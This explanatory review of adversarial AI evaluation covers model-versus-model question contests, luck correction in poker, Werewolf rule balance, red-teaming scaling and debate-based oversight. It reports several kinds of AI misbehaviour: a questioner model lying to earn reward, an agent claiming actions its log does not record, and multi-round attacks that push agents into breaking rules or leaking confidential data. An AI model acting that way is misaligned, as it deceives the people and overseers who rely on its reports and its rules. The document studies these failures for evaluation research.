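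Dishonesty can earn a questioner reward because solvers disagree about how far to trust it. Suppose a program plainly returns 1, and its author lies 41% of the time. Solvers who know both facts should all answer 0.59, so there is no spread and no reward. But if some solvers trust the program and others expect a lie, their answers differ widely. GPT-5.5 encouraged this disagreement by using the same kind of program repeatedly, sometimes with a true commitment and sometimes with a false one.

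The 2.4 figure doesn't mean that a lie raised the reward for the question it was about, because solvers gave their probabilities before seeing the commitment. A history of lying may have caused more disagreement on later questions. Some false commitments may also have been honest mistakes about tricky programs, which would divide the solvers too.

Using the program's real output as the answer would remove the advantage of lying. But plain-English questions have no such output, and Han and colleagues want a test that also works for questions nobody can check. The drawback is that solvers may have to predict the questioner's answer instead of the correct one. For example, one questioner asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to "no".

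Models can also disagree for reasons other than skill or trust. One model asked whether the reader's player name was on a list of five names. The right answer depends on who is reading, so the question can split a panel of equally capable models. Models also copy successful questions. In the plain-English version, repeated questions rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five.

Claude Opus 4.8 did badly as a questioner for a different reason. It put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs, and solvers usually agreed on the answer. It had the third-best solver score but came fifth overall. The overall rank is useful information about how it behaves in a contest, but a reader could easily mistake it for a sign of low ability.

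### Did difficulty follow ability?

Better models generally wrote harder questions. In The Token Games, three models tried all the valid puzzles separately from the duels. They solved 96% of Claude Haiku 4.5's puzzles, 67% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 23% of GPT-5.4's. Across the 18 contestants, the rank correlation between solving and questioning was 0.81.

Xu and colleagues report that when two strong new models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, joined the others in MathDuels, 27.6% of the newcomers' problems went unsolved by at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems by everyone else. The exact figures need some caution because Xu and colleagues count 275 problems from the newcomers, although two models writing 30 problems each would have produced only 60.

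Questioners also raised the difficulty during a match, but it soon levelled off. In The Token Games, opponents solved about 84% of the valid puzzles in the first round and 75% in the sixth. After that, the figure stayed between 74% and 78%.

The difficulty of the problems depended on how the models were asked for them, as well as on the models' ability. Xu and colleagues asked the same four models for problems in three ways. When they simply asked for a problem, solvers got 5.1% wrong. When the model first wrote its own instructions for producing a hard problem, solvers got 9.5% wrong. When it then also had to make the problem harder, they got 25.0% wrong, about five times the rate for the simple request.

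Even with the full procedure, solvers found most of the problems easy. In the main MathDuels tournament, 39% of the problems were answered correctly by every solver. Average accuracy was 82.5% in discrete mathematics, the hardest of the six areas, and 92.2% in probability and statistics.

The best solvers rarely faced a question they couldn't answer. In LivingArena, GPT-5.5's nine opponents had 360 rounds to expose a failure. The panel accepted about 300 of their questions, and GPT-5.5 failed about four of them. In The Token Games, GPT-5.4 failed five of 455 valid puzzles and GPT-5.5 failed 12 of 494.

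Those totals include questions from weak models, so the contest between the two leaders is a better test. GPT-5.4 set 42 puzzles for GPT-5.5. Since GPT-5.5 failed only 12 valid puzzles in the whole tournament, GPT-5.4 won at most 12 of those 42 rounds, or 29%, compared with 60% against all opponents. GPT-5.5 won at most five of the 42 rounds in which it set the puzzle for GPT-5.4.

Henniger and Poesia write that their test "cannot be saturated", and its ratings still separated the two best models. GPT-5.4 finished about 300 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.5, although both solved about 98% of the puzzles they faced. Almost all of that gap came from their puzzle writing, since a solver scores only when the questioner makes a mistake. The tournament was already close to saturated as a test of problem-solving for these two models.

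## How much luck and unfairness does hidden information add, and how is it reduced?

In the first Game Arena study, each pair of models played 40 games of chess but 20,000 hands of poker. The main reason for the difference is luck, though a hand is also much shorter than a chess game. A model can play a hand well and still lose because its opponent held better cards, or because it made a sensible bluff against a strong hand. Hidden information can also make one side's task easier than the other's. And it requires software that shows each player a different part of the game, which creates new ways for a test to go wrong.

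### Luck in a poker match

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play no-limit Texas hold'em in pairs. Each player started every hand with 100 big blinds (the big blind is a forced bet, also used as the unit for measuring results). The models played in blocks of 100 hands and saw the history of the whole block, so they could study how an opponent bet. After each hand, the harness showed both players' cards, even if somebody had folded. In ordinary poker, a player who folds may never learn whether the bet was a bluff, so showing the cards helps a model learn about its opponent within 100 hands.

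The platform reduces luck through duplicate play. It deals the same 100 hands twice, and the models swap seats and cards for the second run. Suppose model A holds aces against kings and wins 60 chips. In the repeat, model B holds the aces and wins 25. A is 35 chips ahead over the two hands, and better cards can't be the reason, because each model held each hand once.

Duplicate play, in which each deal is played twice with the hands swapped, reduces luck in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, but does not eliminate it. If the cards were face up, the two results would always cancel out between perfect players. Because the cards are hidden, perfect players randomise some of their bluffs and calls, so the same deal can end differently each time. If the first player opens every hand with a check, the variance is about 1.39 per hand, of which 0.22 comes from these random choices. Duplicate play removes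 the rest, which cuts the number of hands needed for the same precision by a factor of about six. The saving is probably smaller in full poker, because the two runs of a deal diverge as soon as the models bet differently.

Each pair of models played 10,000 deals twice, and each model played 180,000 hands in total. The winner, GPT-5.2, gained 47 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 54. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hands, so with 3,800 hands it would have been

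7 × √(180,000 / 3,800) ≈ 48

The interval would then have run from about −1 to 95, and GPT-5.2's lead could not have been told from zero.

An earlier tournament, PokerBattle, had about 3,800 hands per model. TechPlugged's *OpenAI’s o3 beats Google, Meta, and Grok in an all-AI poker tournament* reports that nine models took part and o3 won with a profit of $36,691. If the big blind was $20, that is about 48 big blinds per 100 hands, the same size as the margin of error. The luckiest of nine equally good models would typically win more than 35 big blinds per 100 hands by chance. o3's win is therefore weak evidence that it was the best player, though this comparison is rough because PokerBattle seated more than two players at a table.

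After 20,000 hands, the result of a single pairing still has a margin of error of about 21 big blinds per 100 hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's win rate at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Reducing the margin to 5 would take about 353,000 hands at Game Arena's level of noise.

Game Arena's intervals may be wider than necessary, though. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated them by resampling 100-hand blocks. If they drew the blocks individually rather than in mirrored pairs, the calculation left out much of the benefit of duplicate play.

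The same arithmetic applies to games that end in a simple win or loss. The number of games needed to tell a 52% win rate from 50%, with 95% confidence, is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400

The figure of 2,400 games is a minimum, because an agent whose true win rate is 52% will score below 52% in about half of all matches of that length, and its advantage will then go undetected. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 4,900 games.

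### Adjusting each result for luck

Poker researchers also estimate how lucky each player was and correct the result for it. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known version of this remedy, in response to matches like one in which professionals beat a program called Claudico by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. That is a huge margin in poker, yet even after 80,000 hands the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

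AIVAT needs a rough estimate of what each situation in the game is worth. For every chance event, it adds a correction to the player's result:

correction = average estimated value over all possible outcomes − estimated value of the actual outcome

Suppose both players have bet everything, and one of them wins 100 chips if the last card is a heart and loses 100 if it isn't. If the chance of a heart is 20%, that player's position is worth −60 chips on average. If a heart comes, the correction is −60 − 100 = −160, which turns the win of 100 into −60. If it doesn't, the correction is −60 + 100 = 40, which turns the loss of 100 into −60 as well, so the luck of the last card no longer affects the result.

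The adjustment doesn't favour either player in the long run, even if the estimates are inaccurate. If they wrongly put the result at +80 chips with a heart and −80 without one, and the chance of a heart is 20%, the estimates average −48. The adjusted result is then −28 with a heart and −68 without one. These still average −60, but the standard deviation falls from 80 chips to 16. Better estimates remove more of the luck, while bad ones can add noise.

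If the evaluator knows how likely a player is to make each choice, such as how often it bluffs, AIVAT corrects for those choices in the same way. It also averages over the other cards the player could have held, because the opponent couldn't see the player's cards and would have acted the same.

Burch and colleagues tested the method with the same blinds and stacks that Game Arena later used. When they knew one player's action probabilities, the method reduced the standard deviation from 26 chips per hand to 8, so a match needed only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Correcting for the deal alone reduced it to 21, which saved about a third of the hands.

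This is a serious limitation for contests between language models, because evaluators usually don't know either player's betting probabilities. Kim and Sandholm (2026) explain in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that without these probabilities, AIVAT can correct only for the deal. They studied 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus played against professionals. Pluribus lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. An established method that corrects only for the deal lowered the standard error just to 8.5. Pluribus's creators, who knew its betting probabilities, had lowered it to 2.5, and their adjusted result was a gain of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands.

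AIVAT therefore works best when the opponent is a fixed program whose probabilities the organisers know. Provost and colleagues had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program far stronger than any of them. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% margin of error of about 6. Game Arena needed 36 times as many hands for a similar margin. But using a fixed program to reduce noise means giving up opponent-scaled difficulty.

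The saving can be larger still. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) analysed 71,439 hands by 15 set-ups based on language models and found that AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54. Without the correction, it took a median of 74 times as many hands to reach a margin of error of one big blind per hand. That is a loose target, because it equals 100 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice GPT-5.2's winning margin on Game Arena. To halve that margin of error, a typical corrected run needed fewer than 60 hands, while no uncorrected run reached it in the 4,028 to 5,000 hands available.

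Li and colleagues also simulated a tester who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good. Although there was no real difference to find, stopping at the first favourable 95% interval produced a false finding 61% of the time. A tester can avoid this by fixing the number of games in advance, or by using a wider interval designed to stay valid however often the tester checks.

Li and colleagues tried two intervals of the second kind. The more efficient one is approximate, and on AIVAT results it wrongly excluded the true value 12.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The other can give an exact guarantee, but its width depends heavily on the largest possible win or loss. With that interval, AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of only about 1.4.

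AIVAT also gives a dishonest or careless evaluator a new way to get a desired answer. Kim and Sandholm fitted the value estimates after seeing the Pluribus hands. By changing the estimates, they could make each of the 14 players appear to have won or lost, with overwhelming statistical significance either way. An evaluator therefore has to set the estimates before the match.

### Unequal roles

In poker, the players can swap seats to cancel any advantage. Werewolf is harder to even out because the two sides have different jobs, numbers and information. Game Arena's version has two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night the werewolves choose someone to kill, the Doctor chooses someone to protect, and the Seer learns one player's role. Each day the players talk and vote on whom to exile. The villagers' side, which includes the Seer and the Doctor, wins by exiling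 both werewolves. The werewolves win when they equal the villagers' side in number.

Under the standard rules, the villagers' side has a simple and very strong strategy. The Seer announces their role immediately, and the Doctor protects the Seer every night. The werewolves can't kill the Seer and don't know who the Doctor is. Each night, the Seer checks another player and then tells everyone the result.

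Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried four sets of rules to make the game more even. For each set, Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight seats in 500 games.

| Rules | Speaking and voting order | After a tied vote | Limits on the Doctor | Villagers' side won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Random starting player | Random elimination | None | 73.4% |
| Second set | Random starting player | Random elimination | No protecting themselves | 72.4% |
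| Third set | Fixed | No elimination | No protecting themselves | 60.6% |
| Final | Rotating | No elimination | No protecting themselves, or the same player two nights running | 56.7% |

The final rules are clearly more even than the standard ones, and they counter the Seer-Doctor strategy by leaving the Seer unprotected at least every second night. But most of the improvement came with the third set of rules, which still let the Doctor protect the Seer every night. That set changed both the order of play and the treatment of ties, so it is unclear from the study which change mattered. A tied vote that exiles no one probably helps the werewolves, who get another night to kill. Banning repeated protection, the last change, lowered the villagers' win rate by only 3.9 points, within the margin of error of about 6.

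The 56.7% figure also depends on how one model plays. A stronger model might find a new strategy that favours one team or the other. If the werewolves learned to pose convincingly as the Seer, for example, the rules would favour them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that win rates vary with the model, and use the experiment only to compare rules.

The players can also affect the balance of a Werewolf game. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a nine-player version with deepseek-chat in every seat. The villagers' side won 20.5% of 200 games. When the agents also received a running estimate of each player's likely role, the villagers won 39.0% of another 200 games with the same random seeds. This 18.5-point shift, with the same rules and model, was slightly larger than the 16.7-point shift from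 all of Game Arena's rule changes.

Designers could repeat the balance study with each new leading model, and with different models on the two sides. They can also have every model play each role equally often, so that uneven rules don't favour any model, or rate each role separately. If roles rotate, uneven rules require few extra games. Under the P(1 − P) rule, a game that one side wins 73.4% of the time needs only about 26% more rounds than one it wins 56.7% of the time. The bigger problem with the standard rules is that a team can win by following a recipe, so winning is weak evidence that its models persuade others or detect lies well.

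Random roles and teammates also add luck, even under balanced rules. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ranked eight models using 31,472 games and found a consistent order. When they resampled only 1,000 games at a time, the samples averaged two cycles each, in which one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first.

### Leaks, timeouts and default moves

Software faults can be mistaken for skill or a lack of skill. If the software accidentally shows a villager the list of roles, the villager will seem very good at spotting werewolves. If a model's reply arrives too late and the software makes a default move for it, the model will seem to have chosen badly.

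Gao and colleagues built their Werewolf environment to prevent and record such faults. Only the game engine holds the list of roles. Before each decision, the software sends the model only a plain record of what its player is allowed to know. This is safer than giving the model everything and telling it to ignore the secret parts. The software then checks the reply for leaked roles, private reasoning and illegal moves, and substitutes a safe legal move if necessary. It logs every step so that researchers can replay the game.

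The study ran 1,080 games under eight conditions, which differed mainly in who received role estimates and how strongly the prompt told them to use them. It reported faults in detail for one condition, which had 200 games and 11,724 decisions. In that condition, no calls to the model failed, and the software made a default move in 28 decisions (0.24%). The software also intercepted one reply that contained private reasoning and found no leaks that got through.

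That result is encouraging, but the software can count only the leaks it detects. Another check would be to ask each villager to name a werewolf before anyone has spoken. With three werewolves among the eight other players, guesses should be right 37.5% of the time, and a clearly higher rate would suggest a leak.

Even rare faults can affect many games. The 28 default moves average one for every seven games. With about 59 decisions per game, a 1% chance of a fault at each decision would lead to at least one default move in roughly 45% of games, if the faults were independent.

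Default moves can also hurt one side more than the other. In Gao and colleagues' version, the villagers have a witch, who can save or poison a player. If the witch's reply fails, she does nothing by default, and the villagers lose the use of her power. If one werewolf's reply fails, the other werewolves can still choose a victim. An overloaded server could therefore lower the villagers' win rate without any change in how well the models play.

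To check for failed model calls, Gao and colleagues ran 100 games at eight times the parallel load. No calls failed in these games either, so the experiment rules out one cause of bias in their data but can't show how much harm such failures would do. The villagers' side won 30.0% of these games, compared with 39.0% at the lower load. Chance could explain the gap, but 100 games are too few to rule out a real effect.

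Gao and colleagues also cannot explain why the role estimates nearly doubled the villagers' win rate. Agents acted against the top suspect in only about 21% of the relevant decisions. The villagers' side won more often when only the werewolves received the estimates (31.3%) than when only the villagers' side did (25.3%). The extra section in the prompt may have changed how the agents behaved, regardless of what the section contained. Gao and colleagues propose testing this with shuffled estimates, which would keep the format but remove the information.

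Game Arena also uses default moves. If a model makes two illegal moves in a row in poker, the system checks for it when possible and otherwise folds. In an extreme case, a broken connection could therefore produce nearly the same score as bad play. In the benchmark by Provost and colleagues, a program that always folded lost 64.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-4o, which was actually playing, lost 64.9.

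If the event log in Werewolf becomes too long for a model, Game Arena's harness keeps only the most recent 75%. A model might then appear to have forgotten a first-day claim that it could no longer see.

Discarding every game with a default move would introduce a different bias. In Game Arena's chess matches, illegal moves were more common late in the game and against stronger opponents, so discarding those games would remove many that the weaker model was already losing. It is better to publish the rate of default moves for each model and role, along with scores with and without the affected games.

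Some errors that look like software faults come from the model. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 misread suits in about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as two hearts. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes software that reads the table for the model, supplies expert-written advice and narrows the choice of moves. The software reduced three models' losses by 49% to 61%. Because it supplied strategy as well as an accurate description of the table, the experiment can't show how much of the original loss came from misreading the game.

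### What a designer gives up by hiding more

The most visible problem is the number of games needed to reduce the effect of luck. In the benchmark by Provost and colleagues, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost $1,915 for 5,000 hands, or about 38 cents a hand. At that price, the 180,000 hands that each model played on Game Arena would cost about $69,000. Playing them one at a time would take more than two and a half years. An adaptive scheduler can skip games between models of very different strength, but closely matched models still need long matches.

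Matches against people are expensive too. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li and colleagues give the example of Libratus, a program that played 120,000 hands against professionals over 20 days for a prize pool of $200,000. The organisers had fixed the number of hands in advance, so they had to run and pay for all of them, even if the result was clear much earlier.

Hiding more information also makes scores harder to explain. Anyone can check a chess score by counting wins, draws and losses. Pluribus lost chips, and its creators' claim that it was the better player depends on a correction for luck that outsiders can't fully repeat without its betting probabilities. Game Arena's Werewolf winner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, has a rating of 0.10%, which comes from an imaginary contest where one player picks the roles that best separate the models. Li and colleagues recommend publishing every adjusted score up to the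 end of the match, along with the stopping rule, so that others can check a luck-adjusted result.

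## Can a weaker opponent still test a stronger agent?

The best model in a pool can only be tested against weaker opponents from that pool. Testers can compensate by giving the opponent an advantage, such as more attempts, a memory of earlier turns, a prepared plan or knowledge that the agent lacks. In SKATE, weak models could write questions that revealed differences in ability between stronger models, but the questioner only had to write a program, while the solver had to predict its output. In safety tests, the weaker side usually has the harder job, because it has to talk the agent into a mistake.

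### How much ability matters

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how an attacker's success depends on the gap in ability between it and its target. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures. The attacker was a language model trying to get another model, the target, to comply with harmful requests that it should refuse. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four attack methods. They first removed the attackers' safety training, so that a refusal to attack wouldn't look like a lack of skill. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

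Stronger models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and converted each score s to log-odds:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

The gap δ is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. For a typical target, their fitted line is

logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

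The table applies this line to some example scores.

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 31% |
| 50% | 67% | 12% |
| 50% | 80% | 4% |

Ability alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds, though. Four early Llama models resisted attackers much stronger than themselves, probably because of their safety training. Some of them also refused harmless requests, so when an attacker fails against a model like this, the reason may be the model's caution rather than its ability.

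Panfilov and colleagues use the line to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. They assume a human tester would score 89.8% on the exam. Near the top of the scale, the forecast is sensitive to small errors in exam scores. If a target improved from 98% to 99%, the human's predicted success rate would fall from 2.3% to 0.7%, but a few mislabelled questions could account for the extra point. The data are also too coarse to confirm rates this low, because each pairing used only 50 harmful requests, so a single success counts as 2%.

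An attacker trained specifically to attack may also be more effective than its exam score suggests. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that learned to attack by playing against defending models. Its attacks became more complex during training and had some success against every model it trained against. An opponent built to beat one particular agent can also win without being stronger overall, which is the idea behind exploitability. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that specialized training could break their trend, but note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly against newer targets.

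### Do more attempts replace skill?

The fitted line lets us estimate roughly how many extra attempts would make up for lower ability. Within 25 attempts, an attacker that scores 50% on the exam succeeds on 31% of requests against a target with the same score, but on only 4% against a target that scores 80%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the attacker would need about 230 attempts to reach 31% against the stronger target. The real number is probably higher, because requests differ in difficulty and many of the extra attempts would go to the hardest ones.

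With enough attempts, an attacker doesn't need to know which one is best, but it still has to come up with one that works. In these attacks, a model grades each attempt. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker the same and changed the grader. A better grader raised the success rate when only the top-rated attempt counted, but made almost no difference when all 25 did.

### What more turns add

Extra turns help an attacker more than extra attempts if the attacker can learn from the replies. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built 21 scenarios in which an agent does a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, while an attacker tries to make it break a rule. Each battle ends when the attacker first succeeds, or after 15 rounds. The attacker sees the agent's earlier replies, but the agent has no memory of earlier rounds.

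Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, for 945 battles in total. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded against each defender within a given number of rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

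The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds, slightly higher than in their later revision. The figures also depend on what counts as a failure. In the revision, a broader check of the agents' output finds 152 successes instead of 108.

With one round, all three models look almost perfectly safe, so the test barely distinguishes them. With 15 rounds, it shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro is more vulnerable than Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker's success was still rising when the battles ended, so 15 rounds don't establish an upper limit.

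Jain and colleagues ran a separate experiment on three scenarios to find out whether the attackers were learning or just getting more chances. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those that couldn't won none of 36.

But learning from replies also takes skill. The same extra turns helped Claude Opus 4.6 far more than GPT-5.4. As an attacker with a memory, Claude Opus 4.6 won 11 of its 18 battles, while GPT-5.4 won only two of 18. GPT-5.4 may have been less willing, rather than less able, to attack, because this study didn't remove the attackers' safety training.

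In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the three models, attacked the other two and won 14 of 210 battles. Ten of those wins came from a single scenario, in which an agent drafting support replies must never include a certain referral code. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked the same two defenders and won 31 battles across ten scenarios. A tester relying on Gemini, the weaker attacker, would have found one glaring weakness but missed most of the others.

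Much of the attackers' advantage came from the defender's lack of memory. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 won 57.4% of its battles against defenders that forgot each round and 31.5% against defenders that remembered. Whether a defender without memory is realistic depends on the product. An outsider can often open a new session after each refusal, but a system that links sessions could detect the repeated attempts.

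### What this means for fixed lists of attacks

Many safety tests send every model the same list of attacks. This takes few resources and makes models easy to compare, but the attacks don't change based on what a model does. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences unchanged, three times against each of three models. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the model they were developed against, but in only 12% on the other two.

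A low success rate on a fixed list may therefore mean only that the attacks were developed against a different model. Developing them against a stronger model doesn't reliably solve this. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 72% of trials, but those developed against Claude Opus 4.6 beat it in only 8%. A fixed list is better suited to checking whether a developer has repaired a known weakness.

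*Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of the field, found that most work on defences for AI agents still used static tests, and that adaptive attackers often defeat new defences soon after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the number of attack rounds and the make-up of the red team can considerably change a test's result, and that finding no problem doesn't show that the risk is low.

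Scoring a longer attack takes more care, because a partial success can look like a complete one. *GreyZone* (2026) studied automated attacks on whole applications. In one case, an agent refused at first but later leaked confidential information, which a test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed. In another, a banking assistant chose an unauthorised payee but then asked for confirmation and never completed the payment. Counting any sign of cooperation as a successful attack would have exaggerated that failure.

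### Can a prepared plan replace a strong evaluator?

The software around a model can make a large difference to how well it attacks. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which every team used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and wrote its own software for attacking or defending. The best attacking system's success rate was 23.3 percentage points higher than the worst's.

*ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) tests how much such support can achieve. It gives an evaluator model a library of prepared traps, each with a goal and criteria for passing and failing. The evaluator chooses traps, adapts them over a 25-turn conversation, and then scores the agent from three points of view. The agents under test ran on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 and worked in medical triage, privacy and security, code generation or customer support.

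Bousetouane compared a small evaluator, Gemma 4B, which can run on a local computer, with evaluators about as strong as the agents. In seven of the eight combinations of agent and job, the two kinds of evaluator gave overall scores within 0.4 points of each other. The exception was the customer support agent running on GPT-5.5, which the strong evaluator scored 6.6 and the small one scored 9.0. The small evaluator was too lenient about subtle failures, such as disclosing restricted billing details within a fictional story. Bousetouane recommends small evaluators for routine checks and strong ones for high-risk or disputed cases.

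The agreement in seven of eight cases is less impressive than it looks because the strong evaluators gave mostly similar scores. An evaluator that gave every agent 8.6 would have come within 0.4 points in four of the eight cases. The evaluators also disagreed more on the individual measures behind the overall scores. For agents running on GPT-5.5, the small evaluator's median score for following instructions was 1.5 points higher. Only two of the ten median scores for individual measures were within 0.4 points.

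It is also unclear whether the experiment compares how well the evaluators attack. The worked examples label the strong evaluator's scores "rescoring check", and those scores match the main comparison's results for the same agents. If the strong evaluator only rescored conversations the small one had conducted, the comparison can't show what a stronger attacker would have uncovered. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which develops the harness, so an independent comparison would be especially useful.

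A small evaluator can still be useful. In one example, a medical agent claimed that it had escalated a case and added a clinical note, but the software's log recorded neither action. The evaluator only had to compare the claim with the log. It didn't need the skill to think of the question or judge the answer, because it had a prepared trap and the log. However, difficulty no longer rises by itself, because someone has to write new traps as agents improve.

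### Hiding a text to imitate a gap in ability

Knowledge can also substitute for skill, as it does in some experiments on AI debate. In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides who is right. The long-term aim is to let people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Early experiments needed a gap in ability between the debaters and the judge, and an easy way to imitate one was to let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see.

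In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The judges saw the question, two possible answers and the debate, but not the story. Debate raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. A model judge that could read the story reached 92.5%, so for model judges, debate closed about 62% of the gap that hiding the story had created.

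Much of this gain came from showing the judge passages of the story. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotes that were genuine. Model judges did worse when debaters could only argue, and better when they could only quote. The most common reason human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate was that the honest debater had picked poor quotes. Extra rounds of debate didn't improve accuracy.

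Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and hid an article from the judge in three of them. Debate generally helped in those three, but judges did best when they could read the article themselves. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, gained nothing from debate even when the article was hidden. In tasks with no hidden text, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

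Researchers continued to use texts hidden from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the method as "artificially elevating" the debaters' capabilities. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defends it because a judge without the text has to rely on the quality of the arguments, which makes the result more sensitive to reasoning skill. Khan and colleagues' results count against this defence, at least when debaters can use verified quotes, because their judges did better with the quotes alone than with both quotes and arguments.

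### Debate with nothing hidden

Newer experiments use judges that really are less capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) propose that skill at a game rises with general ability only between two plateaus. More ability brings no benefit once a player reaches the upper plateau. Players on the lower one aren't capable enough to play properly, which might explain why Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate.

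Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges did better on questions designed to test truthfulness, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. That is encouraging for supervision, but they estimate that debate succeeds only 51.7% of the time when the supervised model is 400 Elo points stronger than its supervisor. If the judge has to choose between two answers, as in the study by Kenton and colleagues, guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

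In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a setup in which debate does help. One model proposed a solution to a coding problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. Adding the critic made the judge significantly more accurate in three of five model pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

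In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had weighed in. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

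People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself about little-known scientific and technological developments. The table compares the results with those of Khan and colleagues.

| Study | Text hidden from the judge | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
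| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | People | 60% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | No | People | 41% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues | No | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | No | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |

The two studies used different questions, so the table can't show exactly how much difference the hidden text made. Carro and colleagues also arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, which left more room for correction. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. Even so, the large, consistent gains came from the experiments with a hidden text, while the results without one depended on the judge.

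An information gap is different from an ability gap. A debater can close an information gap by quoting the right passage, but a judge that lacks ability may have every relevant fact and still be unable to follow the proof or find the bug. A better argument can help only if the judge is able to check it.

Hidden-text experiments are still useful when the problem is missing information, as it is for a manager who hasn't read the files an AI agent worked on. Similarly, a weak attacker with inside knowledge can test whether an agent withstands a well-informed person, such as a former employee. But an agent that passes this test may still fail against a less informed attacker that is better at working out what to try next.

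## What should be kept secret from developers and from the models under test?

The company that trains a model can also be an evaluator's opponent, because it gains from a high score even if the model is poor at everything the test leaves out. An evaluator can hide the test from the developer, but then outsiders can't check it, and somebody has to guard the secret.

### A game between evaluator and developer

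Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this conflict as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*. The game has a large set of tasks, each weighted by its social relevance, or how often people need it. The evaluator wants to maximize the weighted average score over all the tasks, but has tests for only some of them. The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and score them. The developer then trains a model to get the best score it can. Finally, the evaluator runs the test and publishes the result.

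A developer that knows a test covers only coding and maths has no reason to train for anything else, even if no test question leaks.

Suppose four skills matter equally: coding, maths, translation and giving safe advice. The evaluator has tests only for coding and maths. To represent diminishing returns, assume the score on each skill is the square root of the share of effort the developer spends on it. If the evaluator publishes its tests, the developer splits its effort evenly between coding and maths. The model then scores 71% on each of those and zero on the other two, for an average of 35%.

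If the evaluator instead keeps the test secret, and the developer thinks all four skills are equally likely to appear, the developer does best by dividing its effort evenly. The model then scores 50% on each skill. Its published score falls from 71% to 50%, but its average over the four skills rises from 35% to 50%.

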